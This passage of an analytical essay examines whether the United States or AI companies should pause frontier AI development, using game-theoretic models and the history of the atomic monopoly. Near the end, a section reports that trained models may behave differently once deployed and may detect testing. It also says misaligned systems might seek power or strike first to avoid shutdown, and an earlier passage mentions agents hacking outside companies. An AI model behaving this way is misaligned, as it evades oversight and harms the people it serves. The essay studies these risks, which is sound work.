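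Pausing first is risky because the talks might fail. If the United States had a six-month lead and stopped for four months, it would have two months left for pacing. China would also have a reason to prolong the talks while its developers caught up. The United States could reduce these risks by setting a deadline in advance, or by continuing the pause during the talks only if China showed visible restraint.

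Whether the gamble is sensible depends heavily on how long safety work will take. Suppose a four-month pause had only a 5% chance of leading to a ten-year delay. The average gain would be six months, more than the four months of lead the pause used up. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he considers the lead too short on its own and worth risking for a chance of a long delay. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger would value those four months much more. The calculation also leaves out the increased risk that China wins if the talks fail.

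### The SURA dispute

Companies face a similar choice, and the argument about them has been fiercer. In June 2026 Anthropic said developers needed a way to slow or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. It also warned that slowing alone could reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports. Another LessWrong post, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, objected that this reasoning ignores many of the ways a leading company's pause could affect everyone else.

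Companies sometimes pause briefly on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic's six-week delay came later that year. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both companies paused for their own safety reasons, so these cases are weak evidence about whether competitors would follow a company that paused to encourage them to do the same.

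Around the start of November, Alexander published *Against SURA*, using initials he coined for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA's supporters as people who think that stopping alone and sounding the alarm is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Whatever anyone else does, they want safety-minded companies to stop, worried employees to resign, and countries to practise unconditional unilateral restraint by banning or heavily restricting AI progress.

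Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in Plan C, his name for everything short of a worldwide pause. (The AI Futures Project uses these letters more narrowly.) Under Plan C, it matters a great deal whether the people at the leading companies care about safety, and SURA would remove the ones who do. Alexander also thinks SURA would make a worldwide pause less likely. Mowshowitz summarises the beliefs that Alexander thinks could justify SURA: alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself; racing uses up precious time; and resignations help bring about a pause.

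In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a critic of Plan C, describes how the plan would work. The safety-minded companies would first race to widen their lead. Just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, they would agree to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies caught up.

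Plan C is a version of pacing within the lead that leaves nearly all of the slowing until the end. The companies would have to recognise the critical moment and then agree to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping. In a reply to Buterin, Alexander accepted that they might fail to do this.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that companies need a lead to afford precautions such as extra monitoring. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and competition would push everyone towards riskier choices. He also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, so he sees less to gain from stopping now. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

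### Pauses that can end

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if nobody follows. The company would announce that it had stopped its largest training runs, or all research meant to make AI more capable. It would move the affected staff to alignment and existing products instead of dismissing them. It would also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition later if others wanted to join.

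This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its safety-minded staff and can return to the race if the pause does not work. It would probably lose a few months of progress, which could be most of its lead over its American competitors.

Irving argues that a promise to stop only if others stop is not easier to ask of a company than a promise to stop first, even though any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop with others. The difficulty is that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence. Suppose it promised to pause when its main competitor did, and the competitor then announced that it had ended its largest training runs but continued with small experiments. The company would have to decide whether this counted as a pause, whether the competitor meant to continue it, and whether a third company's silence mattered. It would also have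 to guess how the others would interpret its decision. Irving says that companies don't tend to act on this kind of evidence, and managers who would rather keep going could always find a reason to think the condition hadn't been met. A company that stops first can base that decision on facts about its own work. It will face ambiguous evidence later, when it has to judge whether anyone has followed, but by then it has already stopped, and uncertainty is more likely to prolong the pause than to prevent it.

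The last point also explains why a company might hesitate to stop first. If it extends its pause because it is unsure whether others will join, a competitor can gain ground by appearing ready to join. A fixed end date would limit the loss, and the company could renew the pause if it saw good evidence that others had stopped.

### Whether the safer side should keep racing

Mowshowitz accepts that a worldwide pause probably won't happen and that much of the chance of a good outcome lies in Plan C. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but doubts that every person or group has to. He is unsure how SURA would affect Plan C, but thinks extreme forms could damage it and reasonable ones would probably help. In his view, the burden of proof is on the builders, since anyone making something that might kill everyone needs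 a very good reason to continue.

Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and that Plan C fails this test. Its supporters reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good side, so they should build it first. He thinks this is in practice the same plan that openly nationalist supporters of a race defend, despite its gentler tone. Chinese developers could reason the same way about Americans. If everyone sure of their own good intentions raced, both sides would race, each believing it was acting responsibly.

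Alexander answered that he had always put a joint pause first and a pause among the safety-minded companies second. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply that if bargaining fails, the better side should not simply surrender. Alexander compares SURA to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

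In one of Pace's comparisons, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to defeat the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Alexander's and Pace's comparisons differ in whether the better side adds to the danger by taking part. Ukraine does not risk destroying itself and Russia by making shells, but a careful developer might lose control of a superintelligence. Alexander's comparisons fit best if careful developers would run a much smaller risk than careless ones, while Pace's fit best if nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. Pace also imagines a government that can arrest both groups. The American government has that power over American companies, but no authority has it over the United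 States and China.

### What changes when a state stops

Alexander's case against SURA is stronger for companies than for countries. When a safety-minded company stops, the remaining competitors may be less careful, and by Amodei's figures one of them could take its place within a few months. A government can stop careful and careless companies together. If the American government did so, progress at the frontier would resume when Chinese developers caught up, perhaps 6 to 12 months later, or longer if they depend heavily on copying American models. Those developers may or may not be less careful than the American industry as a whole, including its least careful companies.

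Irving's kind of pause, which a company decides on alone, also carries little antitrust risk, because the relevant law is about agreements. A joint promise between companies is riskier. Lawfare, a website on national security law, discusses a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The antitrust risk of such a scheme depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A government can avoid the problem by ordering all of them to stop, but it would usually need new legislation, and it could not change course as quickly as a company can.

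Irving's point about ambiguous evidence applies even more strongly to states. A company can hear about a competitor's work from former employees and customers, while a government may have to judge a secret project from satellite images and intelligence reports. A president who had promised to stop if China stopped would also face political opponents ready to call any doubtful sign a violation. These problems favour starting with a short pause that ends on a known date, because the government could learn from China's response without first deciding whether China had already stopped.

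States have one important disadvantage compared with companies. A company that stops can ask its government to make its competitors stop too, so it can hope to bring the whole industry to a halt even if none of them wants to stop. A state that stops can only persuade its rival, put pressure on it or offer it something in return.

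## Game-theoretic models of when stopping is rational

A state deciding whether to stop has to weigh losing the race against losing control of superintelligence. Several researchers have built models that compare both outcomes on one scale to find when a self-interested state would hold back. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so these models can't determine what the United States should do. They are more useful for showing which assumptions make restraint rational, including some that are easy to miss.

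### Early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Disaster is less likely when the winner has chosen a higher safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

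Suppose that skill varies evenly between 0 and 1, that nobody knows anyone's skill, and that enmity is 1. Two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. If enmity stays at 1 but the two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

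No team in this model can decide against building AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, comes closer to the choice that governments face. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is below 50%. Being first is worth *G* more than being second. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

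Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The country gains (0.5 − *x*)*G* and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With *G* at 10 and *x* at 0.2, the gain and loss are equal when *c* is 3.

The cost does not affect the choice of a country whose rival is already accelerating. Both countries will incur *c* anyway, so accelerating raises the country's chance of being first from *x* to one half without adding to the cost. A country in this model should therefore never hold back alone, however great the danger. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country creates all of the risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the best strategy could change if a second accelerating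 country added to the risk.

They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. If each country sticks to one policy throughout, restraint is stable when

R > [a/(1 − a)] × [(0.5 − x)G − c]

Here *a* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and *R* is how much more a country gains per round from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. With *G* at 10, *x* at 0.2 and *c* at 2, *R* must exceed 0.11 if *a* is 10%, and 1 if *a* is 50%. So when racing is tempting, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is also doubtful that a country would gain more from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. A threat to accelerate for good if the other side defects makes the condition easier to meet, since mutual restraint then mainly has to be better for a country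 than mutual acceleration. But the threat does little to deter defection if AGI could arrive in the next round or two.

### The model of Roussel and colleagues

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Its model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses.

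| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: the frontrunner's advantage in things like computing power and research | 0 at parity, with no upper limit |
| *W* | Winner's advantage: how much better it is to win safely than to see the rival win safely | 0 to 1 |
| *C* | Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | Can exceed 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence | Above 0 |
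| *s* | Safety level | 1 when pausing, 0.85 when racing |

A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. Both get −*C* if the winner loses control. The chance of losing control is zero for a winner that paused and 15% for one that raced. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers.

When both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This is 50% at parity and about 95% when σ is 0.1 and Δ is 0.3. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost, *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which is 1.5 when σ is 0.1. This boost has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the racing state's capability, and it gives a state that races alone at parity an 82% chance of winning.

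Let *Q* be a state's chance of losing when both choose the same policy. Pausing is then the best reply to a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

and the best reply to a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

Each state has its own *Q*, so there are four thresholds. Depending on which of them *C* exceeds, the states are in one of four "worlds".

| World | Stable outcome | Why |
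|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The danger is so great that racing offers neither state a worthwhile gain |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each state will pause if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival winning outweighs fear of losing control |

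The prisoner's dilemma is one case of Preemption. The Trust world is the trust dilemma.

### Stopping together and stopping alone

Suppose the two states are level, σ is 0.1, and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). A state should then pause if its rival pauses and *C* is above about 1.6, but it should pause while its rival races only if *C* is above about 8.9. The thresholds differ so much because pausing gives up the same chance of winning in both cases but removes much less danger when the rival races.

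| Policies at parity | Own chance of finishing first | Chance of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| Only this state races | 82% | 12.3% |
| Only this state pauses | 18% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 50% | 15% |

Pausing lowers a state's chance of finishing first by 32 percentage points, whether or not its rival pauses. If the rival is also pausing, the state's pause removes a 12-point risk of catastrophe. If the rival continues, the risk falls by less than 3 points, because the rival will probably win and may lose control of its own system.

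Between the two thresholds, a state should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. The confidence required is at least 79% at *C* = 2, 48% at *C* = 3, and 20% at *C* = 5. This fits Katzke and Futerman's point that the worse a mutual race would be, the less a state needs to trust its rival in order to pause.

The thresholds change a lot with the other inputs.

| Situation | Joins a pausing rival if *C* is above | Pauses against a racing rival if *C* is above |
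|---|---|---|
| Parity, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Parity, *W* = 0.5, σ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Parity, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Frontrunner, Δ = 0.3, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always pauses | Always pauses |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.3, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.9 | 17.8 |

Halving the winner's advantage makes both kinds of restraint much easier to justify. Doubling the uncertainty does too, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less.

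With a gap of 0.3, the frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races and *C* is zero, because it still has about an 82% chance of winning and its win would be completely safe. The laggard has only a 5% chance of winning if both pause, but can raise it to 18% by racing, so it pauses only if *C* is above about 3.9. At lower values, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. This outcome, Subversion, closely resembles pacing within the lead.

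Roussel and colleagues argue that governments, researchers and the public have come to see loss of control as a worse outcome since 2023, which makes a stable moratorium more plausible. But in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay for general readers, they concede they have not shown that any state has crossed the threshold. Investment and official rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect to benefit from racing. They also accept that problems of trust and verification could prevent a moratorium that both sides wanted.

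### Whether a pausing state can still win

In this model, the frontrunner can pause and still win because a "pause" means slower, fully safe development. A state that honoured a taboo on superintelligence would not be developing it at all, so it could not win while it stopped.

Changing that one assumption removes the case for stopping alone. In the earlier example of two level states, with *W* at 1, a state that halts while its rival races never wins and bears the full 15% risk, so its expected payoff is −0.15*C*. If it joins the race, its payoff is 0.425 − 0.15*C*. The *C* term is the same in both cases, so racing is better by 0.425 however bad loss of control would be. With a gap of 0.3, racing is better for the frontrunner by about 0.81. Roussel and colleagues' result about unilateral pausing therefore supports slowing down while ahead, but not halting indefinitely.

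As in Chicken, halting alone can be rational if a second racer makes the race more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 10% when the rival races alone and 15% when both race. Joining then adds 5 points of risk, and halting is better if *C* is above 8.5. If joining adds only 1 point, *C* has to be above 42.5. Anyone arguing that a country should stop regardless of what its rival does therefore has to show that the country's participation adds substantially to the danger.

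A temporary halt does less harm to the leader's position, because the leader can resume before the follower catches up. In an illustrative calibration, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to draw level with a halted leader, compared with six by simple subtraction. The follower slows as the gap closes, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to learn. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the extra time depends on the follower being weaker in its own research.

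*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, models mutual restraint as a pause in which nobody builds, and gives it a payoff of zero. A state that races alone either wins or loses control. If losing control is *d* times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + *d*). That threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. As in the RAND model, if the rival races, holding back is never the better choice unless loss of control is certain.

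The post also correctly notes that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, but fear of losing still affects how much the states have to trust each other. With *d* at 9 and a 15% chance of losing control, a state needs to be about 63% confident in its rival if losing is as bad as winning is good, and about 84% confident if losing is five times as bad.

### "Better dead than Red"

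Roussel and colleagues' results depend on how *C* compares with *W*. Relative to a safe win, catastrophe is a loss of 1 + *C* and defeat is a loss of *W*. At parity with σ at 0.1, a state should join a pausing rival if the loss from catastrophe is at least 2.6 times the loss from defeat. It should pause alone, in their sense of the word, if the loss from catastrophe is at least 9.9 times the loss from defeat.

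These ratios are easier to judge as attitudes to risk. If a government facing certain defeat would accept up to a 20% chance of catastrophe for an otherwise certain safe victory, it rates the drop from victory to catastrophe as five times the drop from victory to defeat. On the model's numbers, a government should join a mutual pause if the highest risk it would accept is below about 39%, and pause alone if that risk is below about 10%.

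Since *W* is at most 1 and *C* is never negative, the model leaves out anyone who thinks defeat is worse than catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues likewise exclude enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Some people have held that view, or claimed to. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Someone who took the slogan literally would accept any risk of catastrophe to avoid defeat. With the states at parity, such a person would race even against a rival certain to pause, and raising *C* would change nothing as long as they still thought defeat was worse.

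Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this attitude with Arthur Compton's, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic explosion would destroy the world. If the alternative was certain defeat by the Nazis, that limit implies that he saw the gap between victory and catastrophe as more than 300,000 times the gap between victory and defeat. Compton would be far above both thresholds in the model.

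Even an official with a less extreme view may refuse to stop alone. An official who would accept a 20% risk of catastrophe to avoid defeat should welcome a joint pause but keep racing if China does. A high *k* in Grieco's formula would also push an official against stopping alone. Disagreement over whether to stop alone is about values as well as facts, so better forecasts of AI risk might not resolve it.

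### When greater danger does not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that a worse potential catastrophe does not slow a race already under way. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI takes most or all of the prize, but both states suffer if that AGI is misaligned. Each state compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. The expected harm from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

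Suppose that deployment costs 1, AGI has an 85% chance of being safe, and the state that comes second gets nothing. Each state will then try to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 1/0.85, or about 1.2. But if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 20, deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than (1 + 0.15 × 20)/0.85, or about 4.7. If the loss would be 100, the prize must be worth more than about 18.8. Tan calls the range between the lower and higher thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect a net loss. This region grows as the loss from a catastrophe increases.

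The same cancellation occurs when a state halts completely in Roussel and colleagues' model. In both cases, the state's restraint does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Tan says this model differs from the RAND model because it starts with a rival that is already accelerating, while Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins. This model describes the choice against a committed rival well. It is weak evidence that a race cannot stop, because, like the British railway memorandum of 1903, it leaves out the possibility that neither side goes ahead.

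Tan's most useful addition is the "saviour premium", the extra reason a state has to deploy first if it believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The premium equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in risk, so a loss of 100 and a difference of 5 percentage points give a premium of 5. It grows as the catastrophe gets worse, so the people most worried about AI could have the strongest reason to race. Both sides can believe their own AI is safer, though at most one can be right. This gives some mathematical support to Buterin's objection to Plan C, that everyone who trusts their own good intentions will race.

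Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to go first. If the second state received 40% of it, the prize needed to trigger deployment in the example would rise from about 1.2 to 5.9. If the two shared it equally, neither would gain by going first. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, sharing lowers *W*. But a promise to share only helps if the loser trusts the winner to keep it, and that promise is hardest to believe when the winner has a decisive strategic advantage.

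### Rivals who disagree or can respond

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states put the same value on *C*. Suppose instead that the United States puts *C* at 10 and China puts it at 1, with the two countries level, *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. China would race even if the United States paused. The United States would correctly predict this and pause anyway, which would leave it with the sucker's payoff. So persuading only one government of the danger could be worse for that country than persuading neither, although it would slightly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

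Their model is also played only once, so neither state can change course after seeing what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets players respond to each other. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger grows as that firm gets further ahead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

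Among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, they find that racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, but pacing is not. At medium risk both are equilibria, and at high risk pacing still is but racing is not. Greater danger restrains these firms, unlike the states in Tan's model, because each can pause and expect that its rival also wants to avoid disaster.

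Pacing isn't even in the firms' joint interest unless the risk of disaster is substantial. If developing together at full speed would raise profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as that development, pacing leaves both firms better off only if the effective risk of disaster is above about 10% a year.

Starting a pause late is also a problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, two evenly matched firms pause if they are only a little ahead of safety research but race if they are far ahead. This is because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and the further ahead the firms are, the longer safety research takes to catch up.

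Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did, but that they end up in a war of attrition when they can't observe each other well. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information made a race more dangerous, because the two results involve different kinds of information. When nobody has agreed to restraint, knowing that a competitor is close behind can encourage a team to cut corners, but a team that knows its competitor has stopped can more safely stop too.

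Repeated play doesn't always make cooperation more likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds made the competition worse, as did "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when the model included existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

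A joint pause can also become less stable as it goes on. In Gan's model, both countries' computing power keeps growing while they pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frozen frontier sooner. The trailing country would need twelve months at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. The other country would then have less time to respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth that cost for almost nineteen months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also committed to safety research that the other could verify, the original nineteen months would increase to about twenty-five.

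These figures come from assumed payoffs, but the mechanism seems likely to apply to any long pause that lets computing power grow. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. On Gan's numbers, even halving the cost of monitoring would cover only about half of that time, so the two countries would probably also have to limit how many chips they add.

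## What leading would be worth, and how likely loss of control is

These models' results depend heavily on how much a state gains by winning and how likely it is to lose control of what it builds. Roussel and colleagues, for example, assumed a 15% risk for a state that races. Nearly all the evidence on these two questions concerns AI much weaker than superintelligence.

### How a lead might become dominance

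*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage, "complete world domination". A country could have the best AI and the largest economy in the world without meeting that standard.

People who think superintelligence would meet this standard usually expect an intelligence explosion, which could turn a small lead into a large one. The leader might then use cyberattacks to disable a rival's power grid, communications and AI projects. It might also neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent, by destroying every weapon before launch or by shooting down any that are launched. The deterrent matters most, because Katzke and Futerman's condition for dominance was that superintelligence could defeat it.

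### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

James Fearon argues that nuclear arsenals would survive an attack by a rival with superintelligence, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, while the defender added decoys.

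To have a good chance of destroying a country's entire nuclear arsenal, an attacker must be almost certain of destroying each weapon. If the country has 300 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 5%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is about a 26% chance that at least one survives.

The chances would not be independent if a cyberattack disabled the system that sends launch orders. Fearon replies that countries can disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly and rely on printed code tables. He also expects the damage from such an attack to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a military strike or overthrow the government.

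He is even more doubtful about a perfect missile defence, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as smuggling them into enemy cities. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth would not let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, which the side willing to run more risk can win.

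A lead could still matter a lot in disputes where the rival cares less about the outcome. Fearon thinks China could use better AI targeting against American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Coming second could therefore hurt the United States even if China never gained a decisive strategic advantage.

Fearon's argument has two weak points. An intelligence explosion might not leave enough time to build countermeasures. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and he thinks assuming such powers makes useful debate about policy almost impossible. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon's case seems strong against AI that is somewhat better than people, but weaker against AI as far above us as we are above frogs. Even a superintelligence,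 though, would have to obey the laws of physics and would need factories to turn its ideas into weapons.

### Whether a lead would last

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but countries can go on improving military AI indefinitely. Rivals able to build a new weapon have usually acquired it before long. To win permanently, a country would have to use its temporary lead to conquer its rival, wreck the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson say that politicians who intend any of these should admit it.

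They also think a leader can speed up its followers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors could see from the release alone that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

Some leads last for decades, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. Building stealth aircraft or the machines that print advanced chips requires factories, capital and practical skills that a rival cannot download. This suggests America's lead in chips may last longer than its lead in models, which is also Parrack's view.

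The main challenge to Arbel and Tokson's argument is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. They doubt that this acceleration would last long, because new technologies usually bring diminishing returns and AI would still need more chips and electricity. But they accept that superintelligence could bring "potentially enormous" strategic advantages. This is a large concession, because diffusion protects a follower only if the leader does not use its advantage first.

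Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may require a very wide lead in AI. The most advanced AI imaginable might overwhelm a country with only today's systems, but not one whose AI was a step or two behind. A follower could keep the lead small through theft or sabotage. Military strength may also depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which a country cannot produce quickly if robotics lags behind.

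They use these points to revise the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs start at 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning might not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is right only in the strict sense. With the new numbers, racing ties with restraint if the rival holds back and is better by 1 if the rival races, so a state never does worse by racing than by holding back. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If China were 90% likely to race if the United States raced, American restraint would be the better choice only if it reduced the chance of China racing to below 60%.

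### The atomic monopoly

The United States was once the only country with a revolutionary weapon. Its monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted a little over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Soviet spies helped shorten that monopoly, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

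The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

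The bomb probably helped more with defence. With it, the United States could more easily send most of its troops home while still promising to protect Western Europe, and it may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the aircraft supplying Berlin.

The United States could not simply dictate terms. It had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack, and President Truman did not want to start another world war.

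This one case counts against the idea that a country with a unique weapon can make its rivals obey. But a country with superintelligence could copy it onto more chips much faster than the United States could build bombs in the 1940s. It might also be able to disable a rival without killing millions, which would make its leaders more willing to act. On the other hand, China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union then lacked, so an American lead in AI would begin against a rival much better able to defend itself.

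### Who would hold the power

Citizens of the winning country would also have to worry about their own leaders, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Fearon argues that if AI could give its owner godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. He cites research by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could build an AI workforce loyal to one person and use it to seize power.

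This possibility lowers the winner's advantage. Suppose Americans value a safe American win at 1 and a safe Chinese win at 0, but think there is a 25% chance that an American winner would rule as badly as a Chinese one. The winner's advantage then falls from 1 to 0.75. It falls further if China might use its power mildly.

A president who expected to control the system personally would have much less reason to make this adjustment. Leaders may therefore value winning more than their citizens do, even if both agree on the facts.

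### Why control might fail

Rendall and colleagues explain that developers train AI partly by rewarding good behaviour, but the rewards only roughly match what people want. A system can behave well in training for reasons nobody understands, then behave differently once people use it. Testing may not reveal this, because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested.

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so a system with the wrong goals might seek power. This closely resembles the neorealist argument about why states compete for power. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between people and AI. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, the AI might expect them to shut it down, and both might be tempted to strike first even though they would prefer to cooperate.

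They accept that this outcome is uncertain and quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### What researchers estimated in 2023

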